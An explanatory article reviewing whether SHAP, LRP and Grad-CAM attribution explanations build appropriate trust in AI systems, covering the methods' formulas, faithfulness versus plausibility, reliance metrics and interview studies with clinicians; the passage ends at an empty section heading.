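# Do SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM explanations build users' trust in AI systems? What studies with stakeholders show

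## What do SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM show, and why were they expected to build trust?

SHAP, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) and Grad-CAM are methods for identifying the parts of an input that influenced an AI model's output. For a patient's record, they usually produce a ranked chart of the patient's details, and for a photograph or scan, a coloured overlay on the image. Researchers published the three methods between 2015 and 2017. Developers now offer them to doctors, fraud analysts and other people who must decide what to do with a model's output, often on the grounds that people who can see what a prediction is based on should trust it more and be readier to use it. Researchers have since tested that expectation with interviews, questionnaires and controlled experiments.

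Here, a model is a program that turns an input into a prediction. Developers train it on past cases with known answers rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit those answers reasonably well. The weights then stay fixed. A doctor can enter a new patient's features, such as age and blood pressure, and get back a prediction, such as a 30% risk of heart disease. A large model may combine its inputs through millions of weights, so the doctor could read every weight and still not know why the prediction was 30% and not 10%.

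SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM are "post-hoc" methods, meaning that they use a separate calculation to explain one prediction of a trained model, without changing the model. They are also attribution methods, which give each input (a feature or a pixel) a score for its contribution to the output. A feature-importance chart ranks the inputs by score, and a heatmap, also called a saliency map, shows the scores as colours over an image.

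### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the model's prediction for a patient and its average prediction.

Suppose the average prediction is a 10% risk. The prediction is 20% given only this patient's age, 14% given only the blood pressure, and 30% given both. SHAP divides the 20-point rise by averaging what each feature adds over the possible orders. Age adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and 16 if it comes after blood pressure (from 14% to 30%), so it gets 13 points. Blood pressure adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so it gets 7. Together they account for the whole 20-point rise.

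The general formula does the same for any number of features:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here F is the set of all features, S is any group of features without feature i, and f(S) is the expected prediction given only the features in S. The term in square brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature i is added to S. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which the features before i are exactly those in S. With two features, this fraction is one half for each possible S.

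In this example, age alone adds 10 points and blood pressure alone adds 4. Another 6 points appear only when the two occur together, and SHAP gives 3 of them to each. A user who sees only the final scores cannot tell that age's 13 points include 3 that depend on blood pressure.

Most models cannot take an input with blanks in it, so SHAP handles missing features by averaging over their values in a set of background data. The 10% starting point is also an average over this data, so it depends on which data is chosen. The number of groups S doubles with each added feature, and 20 features give more than a million groups. SHAP software therefore uses approximations, often assuming that features vary independently, even though features such as age and blood pressure do not.

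SHAP was attractive because of a uniqueness proof. Lundberg and Lee listed three properties: the scores add up exactly to the output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Among methods that build an explanation by adding up scores, only Shapley values have all three. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only how the scores relate to the model's output, not how they relate to anything outside the model.

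SHAP users typically see a *waterfall plot*. According to the software documentation, it starts from the expected output at the bottom, and each row then shows how much a feature raises (red) or lowers (blue) the prediction. SHAP's reference page adds that the software sorts the features by the size of their scores and groups the smallest together if they don't all fit in the chart, which has ten rows by default. For the patient above, the chart would start at 10%, add a red bar of 7 points for blood pressure and a longer one of 13 for age, and end at 30%.

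### LRP

SHAP in its general form only compares a model's outputs, while LRP needs access to the model's internal workings. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to find out how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's decision.

Image classifiers are mostly neural networks, which consist of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes the values from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and passes the result on through a simple function. The last layer holds a score for each class, for instance "cat". LRP starts from that score, calls it relevance, and passes it back through the network one layer at a time until it reaches the pixels. The simplest rule for doing so is

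$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of a neuron j, $z_{ij}$ is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to j (its value times the weight), and $z_j$ is the total that j received. Each neuron hands its relevance down in proportion to what it got from below. Say a neuron has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which total 4. It passes down 6, 4 and −2, and these again sum to 8. A neuron in the lower layer adds up whatever it receives from all the neurons above it, and the procedure repeats.

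Every layer's relevance should therefore add up to the output score in principle. *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017), which applied LRP to words instead of pixels, describes this conservation as the main idea of the method. It holds only roughly in practice. If the neuron in the example also had a bias of 1, its total would be 5, it would pass down only 6.4 of its 8 units, and the bias would absorb the rest. The shares also become huge when $z_j$ is close to zero. Bach and colleagues fixed this by adding a small number to the denominator, which absorbs some more relevance.

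Bach and colleagues also described LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single method, so different legitimate rules can give different scores for the same prediction. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2020), for example, used one rule for the last layer of its networks and another for the earlier layers. The resulting heatmap shows a pathologist a fine-grained pattern over the tissue image, with red pixels counting in favour of the class and blue pixels counting against it. Blank areas can also be coloured, because a missing feature can be evidence. In Bach and colleagues' account of handwritten digits, part of the evidence for a "1" is the absence of the horizontal bar that would make it a "7".

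### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for convolutional networks, a type of neural network for images. The layers of these networks produce feature maps, which are small grids that each record how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. One map might respond to fur and another to wheels, though nobody labels them. Grad-CAM combines the maps from the last convolutional layer into one.

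It begins by finding out how much each map matters for the class in question. The gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ measures how much the score $y^c$ for class c would change if the value in cell (i, j) of map k went up slightly. Grad-CAM averages this over all Z cells of the map to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets everything below zero to zero (the function called ReLU):

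$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

If two maps are weighted 0.5 and −0.2, a cell with the values 4 and 1 scores 1.8 and is highlighted, while a cell with the values 0 and 5 scores −1 and is left dark. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they wanted only the regions that support the class; without that step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object. As a result, Grad-CAM users never see evidence against a prediction, which SHAP charts and LRP heatmaps do show.

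Grad-CAM's map is coarse because it is computed on the grid of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer had 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. They chose it as a compromise, since earlier layers keep fine detail but respond to simple patterns, while later layers discard location. Software then stretches the grid to fit the photograph and smooths the joins between cells. The user sees a soft, warm-coloured blob over, say, a dog's head, but its smooth outline comes from the stretching rather than from the network.

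SHAP also works on images. In *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) drew SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM explanations as heatmaps over photographs, all in the same colours. A result for SHAP may therefore concern a bar chart in one study and a heatmap in another.

### What the scores leave out

None of the three calculations uses the correct answer. Age gets its 13 points and blood pressure its 7 whether or not the patient later falls ill, because the scores divide up the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog, imperceptibly to a human eye, so that a network classified it as an airliner with more than 99.99% confidence. Grad-CAM still located both animals when it was run for the "cat" and "dog" classes. They reasonably counted this as robustness, but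 it also means that a heatmap for "cat" can sit exactly on the cat while the network gives "cat" almost no probability. They also wrote that some of the network's ordinary mistakes "seem justifiable" with Grad-CAM. This helps an engineer looking for the source of a known fault, but is less obviously useful to someone who has to notice the fault in the first place.

The scores do not identify causes either. Seven points for blood pressure do not mean that a drug that lowers it would cut the patient's risk by seven points. The model may have learned that blood pressure goes along with something else, such as weight or kidney disease, and the Shapley formula cannot distinguish such a correlation from a causal effect. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which Lundberg himself co-wrote with Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, warns against assuming that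 tools like SHAP can show decision makers which features to change to get different outcomes. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) also notes that post-hoc methods generally do not describe causal relationships.

Heatmaps also show where in an image a model found evidence without showing what that evidence was. A warm patch on a chest X-ray could cover a shadow in the lung, the edge of a rib and a label printed by the hospital, and any of them might be what the model responded to. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged that Grad-CAM could easily locate the cat in a picture but left it unclear why the network had called it a "tiger cat". They built a sharper variant, Guided Grad-CAM, which highlighted the stripes and pointed ears. Even finer maps leave some guesswork, however. When Bach and colleagues drew heatmaps for an older kind of cat classifier, positive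 scores also fell on wood and plaster. They suggested that the classifier was responding to textures like fur, which is probably right, but this was their own interpretation because the heatmap showed only locations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

People fill gaps in an explanation with what makes sense to them, so researchers distinguish between faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computed, while plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since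 the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that users can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. When people rate explanations, they are rating plausibility, or how convincing the explanations seem to them.

Better decisions do not prove that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to follow the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve even though every explanation was false. They admit the example is contrived, but any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect. Their second 2020 paper,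 *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

They also think perfect faithfulness is impossible, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. In an early attempt to measure this, reported in the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the results with the heatmaps. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and between 0.168 and 0.220 for three other methods. Even Grad-CAM's agreement was weak, and researchers have since asked whether some heatmaps depend much on the trained model.

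Lundberg and Lee claimed that SHAP scores agreed better with human intuition than those of earlier methods. Agreement with intuition is plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg list the SHAP paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness.

### Where the expectation of trust came from

The link between attribution and trust is older than SHAP and owes much to LIME, a method that *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by greying out patches of a photograph, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model's predictions for inputs close to the original. The weights serve as the explanation.

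Ribeiro and colleagues warned that people will not use a model they do not trust. They distinguished trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. In their example, a model tells a doctor that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can then use their knowledge of flu to accept or reject the prediction.

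Their best-known experiment was about distrust. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it in effect learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right, but it labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered again after seeing the same ten pictures with LIME explanations, which highlighted the snowy background.

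| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment shows that an explanation can expose a crude flaw, but it is weak evidence for anything broader. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. The same students answered twice with no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from seeing the pictures a second time. The students also knew what a misleading correlation was, which most doctors and analysts have not studied, and the flaw was one that anybody can recognise in a picture. The test included no good classifier, so it could not show whether explanations also raise trust in a model that deserves it. It also used LIME rather than SHAP, LRP or Grad-CAM.

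Another example in the same paper shows the opposite effect. A network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this explanation "enhances trust in the classifier" even though the top prediction was wrong, because the error was a reasonable one. That may be a fair judgement of the classifier as a whole, but for someone who has to act on that one prediction, the added trust is misplaced.

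In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, turned the idea into a programme. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of techniques that let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and cited LIME as one promising direction. The intended users included intelligence analysts who receive a recommendation from an algorithm and must decide whether to pursue it. Their trust has to be appropriate because they must also weed out the algorithm's false alarms. DARPA acknowledged that explanations might help or harm users' performance, and planned to compare the new systems with existing ones. The research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*.

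A slide in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by the programme's manager, Gunning (2017), lists questions a user would want to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" An attribution score partly answers the first. To answer the other two, a user needs to know how often the model is right and on what sort of case, and dividing a single output into parts cannot provide that information.

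The inventors of the three methods had similar hopes. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, wrote in 2015 that a human expert could use heatmaps to verify a classifier's decision intuitively. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, stated in their introduction that interpreting a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust", but offered no evidence for it there. Selvaraju and colleagues, who introduced Grad-CAM, showed 54 online workers heatmaps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured the more accurate network, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with an older kind of heatmap. The workers could therefore tell the stronger network from the weaker one, but no group worked without heatmaps for comparison. The study also used only images that both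 networks had classified correctly, so it did not test whether the workers could catch an error.

In 2025, Atf and Lewis described a commonly held assumption that explaining an AI system inherently boosts users' trust in it. This assumption had lost the earlier qualifier that the system should have earned that trust. In the wolves and huskies example, the explanations were useful because they reduced trust.

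## What is trust in an AI system, and how do studies measure it?

Researchers can judge whether a change in trust is good only if they know how users feel about a system, whether users act on its output, and how often that output is right. Studies often measure only one of these, and some mislabel it as another.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

AI researchers mostly take their definition of trust from older work on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A doctor whose model predicts a 30% risk of heart disease is in this situation, because the number may be wrong and the patient suffers if it is. Reliance is acting on the prediction, for example by prescribing a drug. Researchers can observe reliance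 directly, but they have to ask people about trust, so they measure reported trust.

Trust generally makes people rely on a system more. Lee and See argued that it guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex to understand fully, as it is for the doctor. But people can also have one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Another customer might trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) adds that time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect reliance, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

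Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing what they do, because the two are only fairly loosely linked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of their reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

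A system's trustworthiness is how often it is right, and on which cases. SHAP, LRP and Grad-CAM don't change the model, so they can't make it more trustworthy. They can only move the user's trust closer to the level the model's accuracy justifies, or further from it. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases, and explanations persuade the doctor to follow the model every time. The doctor's decisions improve if the model is right in 90% of cases and get worse if it is right in 60%, though trust could rise by the same amount either way.

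Lee and See used "misuse" for failures that occur when people rely on automation inappropriately, and "disuse" for failures that occur when people reject what it can do. One person can do both with the same system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) points out that people always have some mixture of justified and unjustified trust and mistrust in a computer. A radiologist might be right to trust a model on fractures and wrong to trust it on tumours, so no single level of trust would suit both.

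### Rating scales

One of the most widely used trust questionnaires is a twelve-statement scale that Jian and colleagues published in 2000. Respondents rate statements such as "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system", "The system is dependable" and "I can trust the system". According to *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022), later scales typically build on this one. Hoffman and colleagues thought the first four statements all measured the same thing. When researchers average the answers, those four statements make suspicion a third of the score. Hoffman and colleagues also objected that another statement refers to the system's integrity without explaining what integrity means in a machine.

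Hoffman and colleagues built a trust scale for explainable AI, mostly from statements in earlier scales. Respondents answer on five points, from "I agree strongly" to "I disagree strongly". The statements include "I am confident in the tool", "I am wary of the tool", that the tool "can perform the task better than a novice human user", and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". A well-informed user of a model that is right in 80% of cases should disagree with the last statement, but disagreeing lowers the trust score. A very high score can therefore be a sign that the user has misunderstood the model.

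Timing is another difficulty, because the scale is meant for people with considerable experience of the system. Hoffman and colleagues advised against using it straight after an explanation, before people have worked with the tool. They also objected that existing scales treated trust as fixed and measured it once, at the end, and they recommended measuring it repeatedly. A user may start out cautious, gain trust from a good explanation, and lose it when the model makes a mistake that no human would make.

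Papers often report a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to show that their questionnaire is reliable. It measures how closely the answers to different statements correlate. Schemmer and colleagues obtained a high value, 0.89, for four statements, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". People who agreed with one statement therefore tended to agree with the others, but alpha doesn't measure whether their trust matched the AI's accuracy or whether they would follow its advice.

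Explanations can also raise scores on one part of a trust questionnaire without raising the others. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge loan applications with an AI's advice. Some saw only the advice, and others could also explore explanations, including SHAP. Most of the groups with explanations rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the group without them did. Ratings for reliability and competence, and for trust itself, did not differ significantly.

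### Agreement and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the AI's output:

$$\text{agreement fraction}=\frac{\text{final decisions that match the AI}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

This also counts cases in which the user would have given the same answer without advice. Some researchers therefore ask for the user's answer both before and after they show the AI's output. They can then calculate the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer.

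For numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, researchers use the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance between the user's first estimate and the AI's estimate that the user moves after seeing the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a user first estimates 30, sees the AI's estimate of 40, and revises to 37. The weight of advice is (37 − 30)/(40 − 30) = 0.7. A value of 0 means the user kept the first estimate, and 1 means the user adopted the AI's. The value is negative if the user moved away from the AI's estimate and above 1 if the user moved past it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the AI's, and small revisions can produce very large values when the two are close, so researchers may exclude such cases.

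The weight of advice does not depend on the correct answer. If the true value in the example is 40, the user's error shrinks from 10 to 3. If the true value is 32, the error grows from 2 to 5, but the weight of advice is 0.7 in both cases. A mean of 0.5 also doesn't show whether everyone moved halfway towards the advice or half the people adopted it and half ignored it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) note that many authors call the weight of advice a measure of trust, although it records behaviour.

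### Why agreement can rise much faster than accuracy

Suppose a user makes 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the user follows 70 of the right outputs and 12 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user follows 78 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones. Overriding a wrong output gives the correct answer because there are only two options.

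| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 12 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Agreement with the AI | 82% | 96% |
| Correct decisions | 70 + 8 = 78 | 78 + 2 = 80 |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong outputs followed) | 60% | 90% |
| Under-reliance (share of right outputs rejected) | 12.5% | 2.5% |

Agreement rises by 14 points because the user accepts eight more correct outputs and six more wrong ones, so the user makes only two more correct decisions. The explanations would look very effective in a study that reported only agreement, and harmful in one that reported only over-reliance. Whether they help overall also depends on how serious the errors are. If the six newly accepted errors are missed tumours and the eight gains are unnecessary scans avoided, the explanations do more harm than good.

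Schoeffer and colleagues write the arithmetic as

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{final}}=A_{\text{correct}}+O_{\text{correct}}$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of all cases in which the user adheres to a right output and $O_{\text{correct}}$ is the share in which the user overrides a wrong one. The AI's own accuracy is $A_{\text{correct}}$ plus the share of cases in which the user wrongly overrides it. The user therefore beats the AI only by making more correct overrides than wrong ones. Without explanations, the user in the example makes 8 correct and 10 wrong overrides and ends up two cases below the AI. With explanations, there are two of each, and the user only matches what the AI would have achieved alone.

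A user can also reach the same accuracy by relying on the AI less. If the explanations had instead helped the user reject two more wrong outputs and changed nothing else, the user would still have made 80 correct decisions, but agreement would have fallen from 82% to 80%. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue for reporting reliance and accuracy together.

In the example, explanations also make the user worse at telling good advice from bad, which the accuracy figures don't show. Without explanations, the user follows 87.5% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 27.5 points. With explanations, the gap is only 7.5 points. The user's accuracy improves only because following an AI that is usually right tends to lead to correct answers.

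*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a study of explanations in ordinary language rather than attribution scores. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 37.7% of incorrect advice with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference, and the study found no evidence that they had become better at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice.

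However, it can be reasonable to follow advice that turns out to be wrong. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which a person might learn to recognise. If the AI's 20 errors are random and the user is right less often than the AI, the user does best by following it every time, yet would score 100% for over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. It separates two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell cases apart. An explanation meant to produce appropriate reliance should reduce the second loss, while simply stating the AI's accuracy might be enough to reduce the first.

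### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The table above does not show what the user would have decided alone. A user who follows a wrong output may have abandoned a correct answer or may have been wrong from the start, and only in the first case did the AI do any damage. Schemmer and colleagues therefore collect a first answer and count only the cases in which the user and the AI disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of correct advice that users accept after starting with a wrong answer:

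$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that users keep when the AI is wrong:

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each. Suppose that, in the 100 cases, the user's first answer is right in 60 of the 80 that the AI gets right and in 10 of the 20 that it gets wrong, and that the user never changes an answer that the AI confirms. The user and the AI agree from the start in 70 cases. In 20 others, only the AI is right, and without explanations the user accepts its advice in 10 of them. In the remaining 10, only the user is right, and without explanations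 the user keeps the correct answer in 8. With explanations, the user accepts correct advice in 18 of the 20 cases and keeps a correct answer in 2 of the 10. Relative AI reliance therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while relative self-reliance falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

In 2025, He and colleagues found a similar pattern among real users. Participants with a dashboard of explanations agreed with the AI in 86% of final decisions, compared with 74% among those who saw only its advice. Relative self-reliance was 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.57 without it. Accuracy did not differ significantly (65% with the dashboard and 62% without it), and the AI alone was right in 70% of cases. The dashboard offered SHAP and four other kinds of explanation, so the study does not show how much SHAP contributed.

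Schemmer and colleagues got a different result in 2023 when they asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of them saw words highlighted by LIME. Relative AI reliance was 0.39 with the highlights and 0.30 without, a borderline significant difference. Relative self-reliance hardly differed (0.69 and 0.72). Reported trust was almost identical, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour. The test was unusual, though, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which the AI was right only half the time.

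Asking users for an answer before they see the AI's output has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many people in real jobs see the output before they have formed a view, and that those who commit to an answer first may cling to it. Numerical estimates also need a different rule because few are exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues check whether the model's error was smaller than the user's own and whether the user moved towards the model's estimate.

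Researchers also disagree about how to combine the two sides. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists studies that report them separately, add them up, divide one by the other or treat them as two dimensions. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, divide relative AI reliance by the share of correct first answers that users give up for wrong advice. In the worked example, this ratio falls from 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.1 as users give up more correct answers. But the ratio is undefined for a perfect user, who never gives up a correct answer, because the denominator is zero, so reporting both numbers is clearer.

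### Which measures studies use

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance from users' behaviour. Most used several measures.

| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
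| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Users' confidence in their decisions | 8 |
| Trust in automation questionnaire | 5 |
| Other ratings of trust | 4 |

At least five studies measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. This favours anything that makes people sceptical, because a user who ignores the AI completely never over-relies on it.

Raees and Papangelis found that researchers use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably, and often count simply adopting advice as appropriate reliance. They also found three competing ways of classifying the same behaviour, in which a user starts with a wrong answer, sees correct advice and changes to the right answer. Ten studies used a traditional scheme, in which this is appropriate reliance. Another ten used the scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, in which it is correct AI reliance. Two used a third scheme,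 in which it is "beneficial over-reliance", even though the advice was correct.

Two papers can calculate over-reliance differently, so readers can't compare their figures without checking the formulas. The worked example counted over-reliance as a share of all the AI's errors, which gave 60% without explanations and 90% with them. In Raees and Papangelis's own list of formulas, over-reliance includes only correct first answers that the user changed to wrong ones, as a share of all initial disagreements. The same user would then score 2 out of 30, or 7%, without explanations and 8 out of 30, or 27%, with them.

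Other studies in the field are probably less careful than these 22, because the review left out experiments that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI, and 20 tested people without relevant expertise. Most of these participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, but Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability.

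## What do domain experts say when they are shown these explanations?

Most experiments on appropriate reliance test people without relevant expertise, while interview studies usually recruit domain experts. Interviewers show an explanation to the doctors, nurses or company staff who would have to use it and ask what they think of it. In think-aloud studies, participants also say what they are thinking as they work through cases. These studies show what experts need, what they misunderstand and why they reject an explanation. They do not measure how an explanation affects decisions, because that requires a comparison with people who decide without it.

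### Why clinicians like SHAP charts

For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart patients: twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Each looked at the same patient in a prototype that uses seven blood values to estimate the risk that heart failure is about to worsen suddenly. The interviewers showed them three explanations of the prediction, in varying order. One was a SHAP bar chart. Another was a table of counterfactuals, small changes to the blood values that would have changed the prediction. The third was an anchor, a rule giving the conditions on two blood values under which the model predicts a high risk.

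| Number of participants, out of 15 | SHAP | Counterfactuals | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked it first | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Said it helped them understand the prediction | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Said it matched their own clinical experience | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Commented positively on trust | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| Commented negatively on trust | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Found some part of it unclear | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Participants ranked SHAP first by a wide margin, mostly because its chart was quick to read. They complained that the counterfactuals had too many digits, and ten participants thought they learned little or nothing new from the anchor. But counterfactuals did as well as SHAP on trust, so the explanation participants liked most did not clearly give them the most reason to trust the prediction.

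The interviewers' question about trust was well worded, asking whether each explanation helped people recognise when to trust the model and when to be wary. However, everyone answered after seeing a single prediction, so nobody could find out whether the chart would help them spot a bad one. The interviewers also asked what the explanations revealed about the model's accuracy, and nine participants answered positively for SHAP. This is worrying because a SHAP chart doesn't show how often a model is right. The model was a proof of concept built from 173 sets of laboratory values, and Haas and colleagues state that it is not good enough for clinical use.

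Dutch clinicians had a similar preference but were more suspicious of it. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) reports interviews with 11 people from fields including general practice, radiology and surgery. The researchers used a simple invented case to explain a SHAP bar chart, counterfactuals and a model made of short weighted rules. Most interviewees preferred the SHAP chart, which they could take in at a glance. But one asked "is it really then that simple?", and another found it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. Two of the ten who discussed the question said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased towards it.

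Their suspicion is reasonable, since a SHAP chart does not show how features combine. Röber and colleagues expect this simplicity to lead some users to accept a chart too readily because it confirms what they already think. They also expect that experienced clinicians may dismiss it because they know the real reasons are more complicated.

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) asked ten hospital clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to rate explanations of predictions about whether Covid-19 patients needed to be in hospital. Five specialised in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. Each saw ten real cases, each with three explanations. Two of these, SHAP and AraucanaXAI, explained the same complex model. AraucanaXAI approximates a model's behaviour near one patient with a small decision tree. The third explanation came from a different model,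 a Bayesian network, which represents how the variables depend on each other. Its developers consider it understandable without a separate explanation.

SHAP was again the favourite overall, but preferences varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose it 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it only 44% of the time and AraucanaXAI 36%. An emergency doctor who thought aloud during the task liked AraucanaXAI's trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Two clinicians rated each case independently, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or useful the explanations were. A developer who tests an explanation on only one or two doctors could therefore easily get the wrong impression.

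The emergency doctor and an infectious disease specialist who also thought aloud each spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP chart. They spent more than 30 seconds on an AraucanaXAI tree and between 20 and 30 on the network, which they often skipped. Reading a chart this quickly is an advantage on a busy ward, but it leaves little time to check the chart against everything else about the patient.

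### Agreement with the expert's own reasoning

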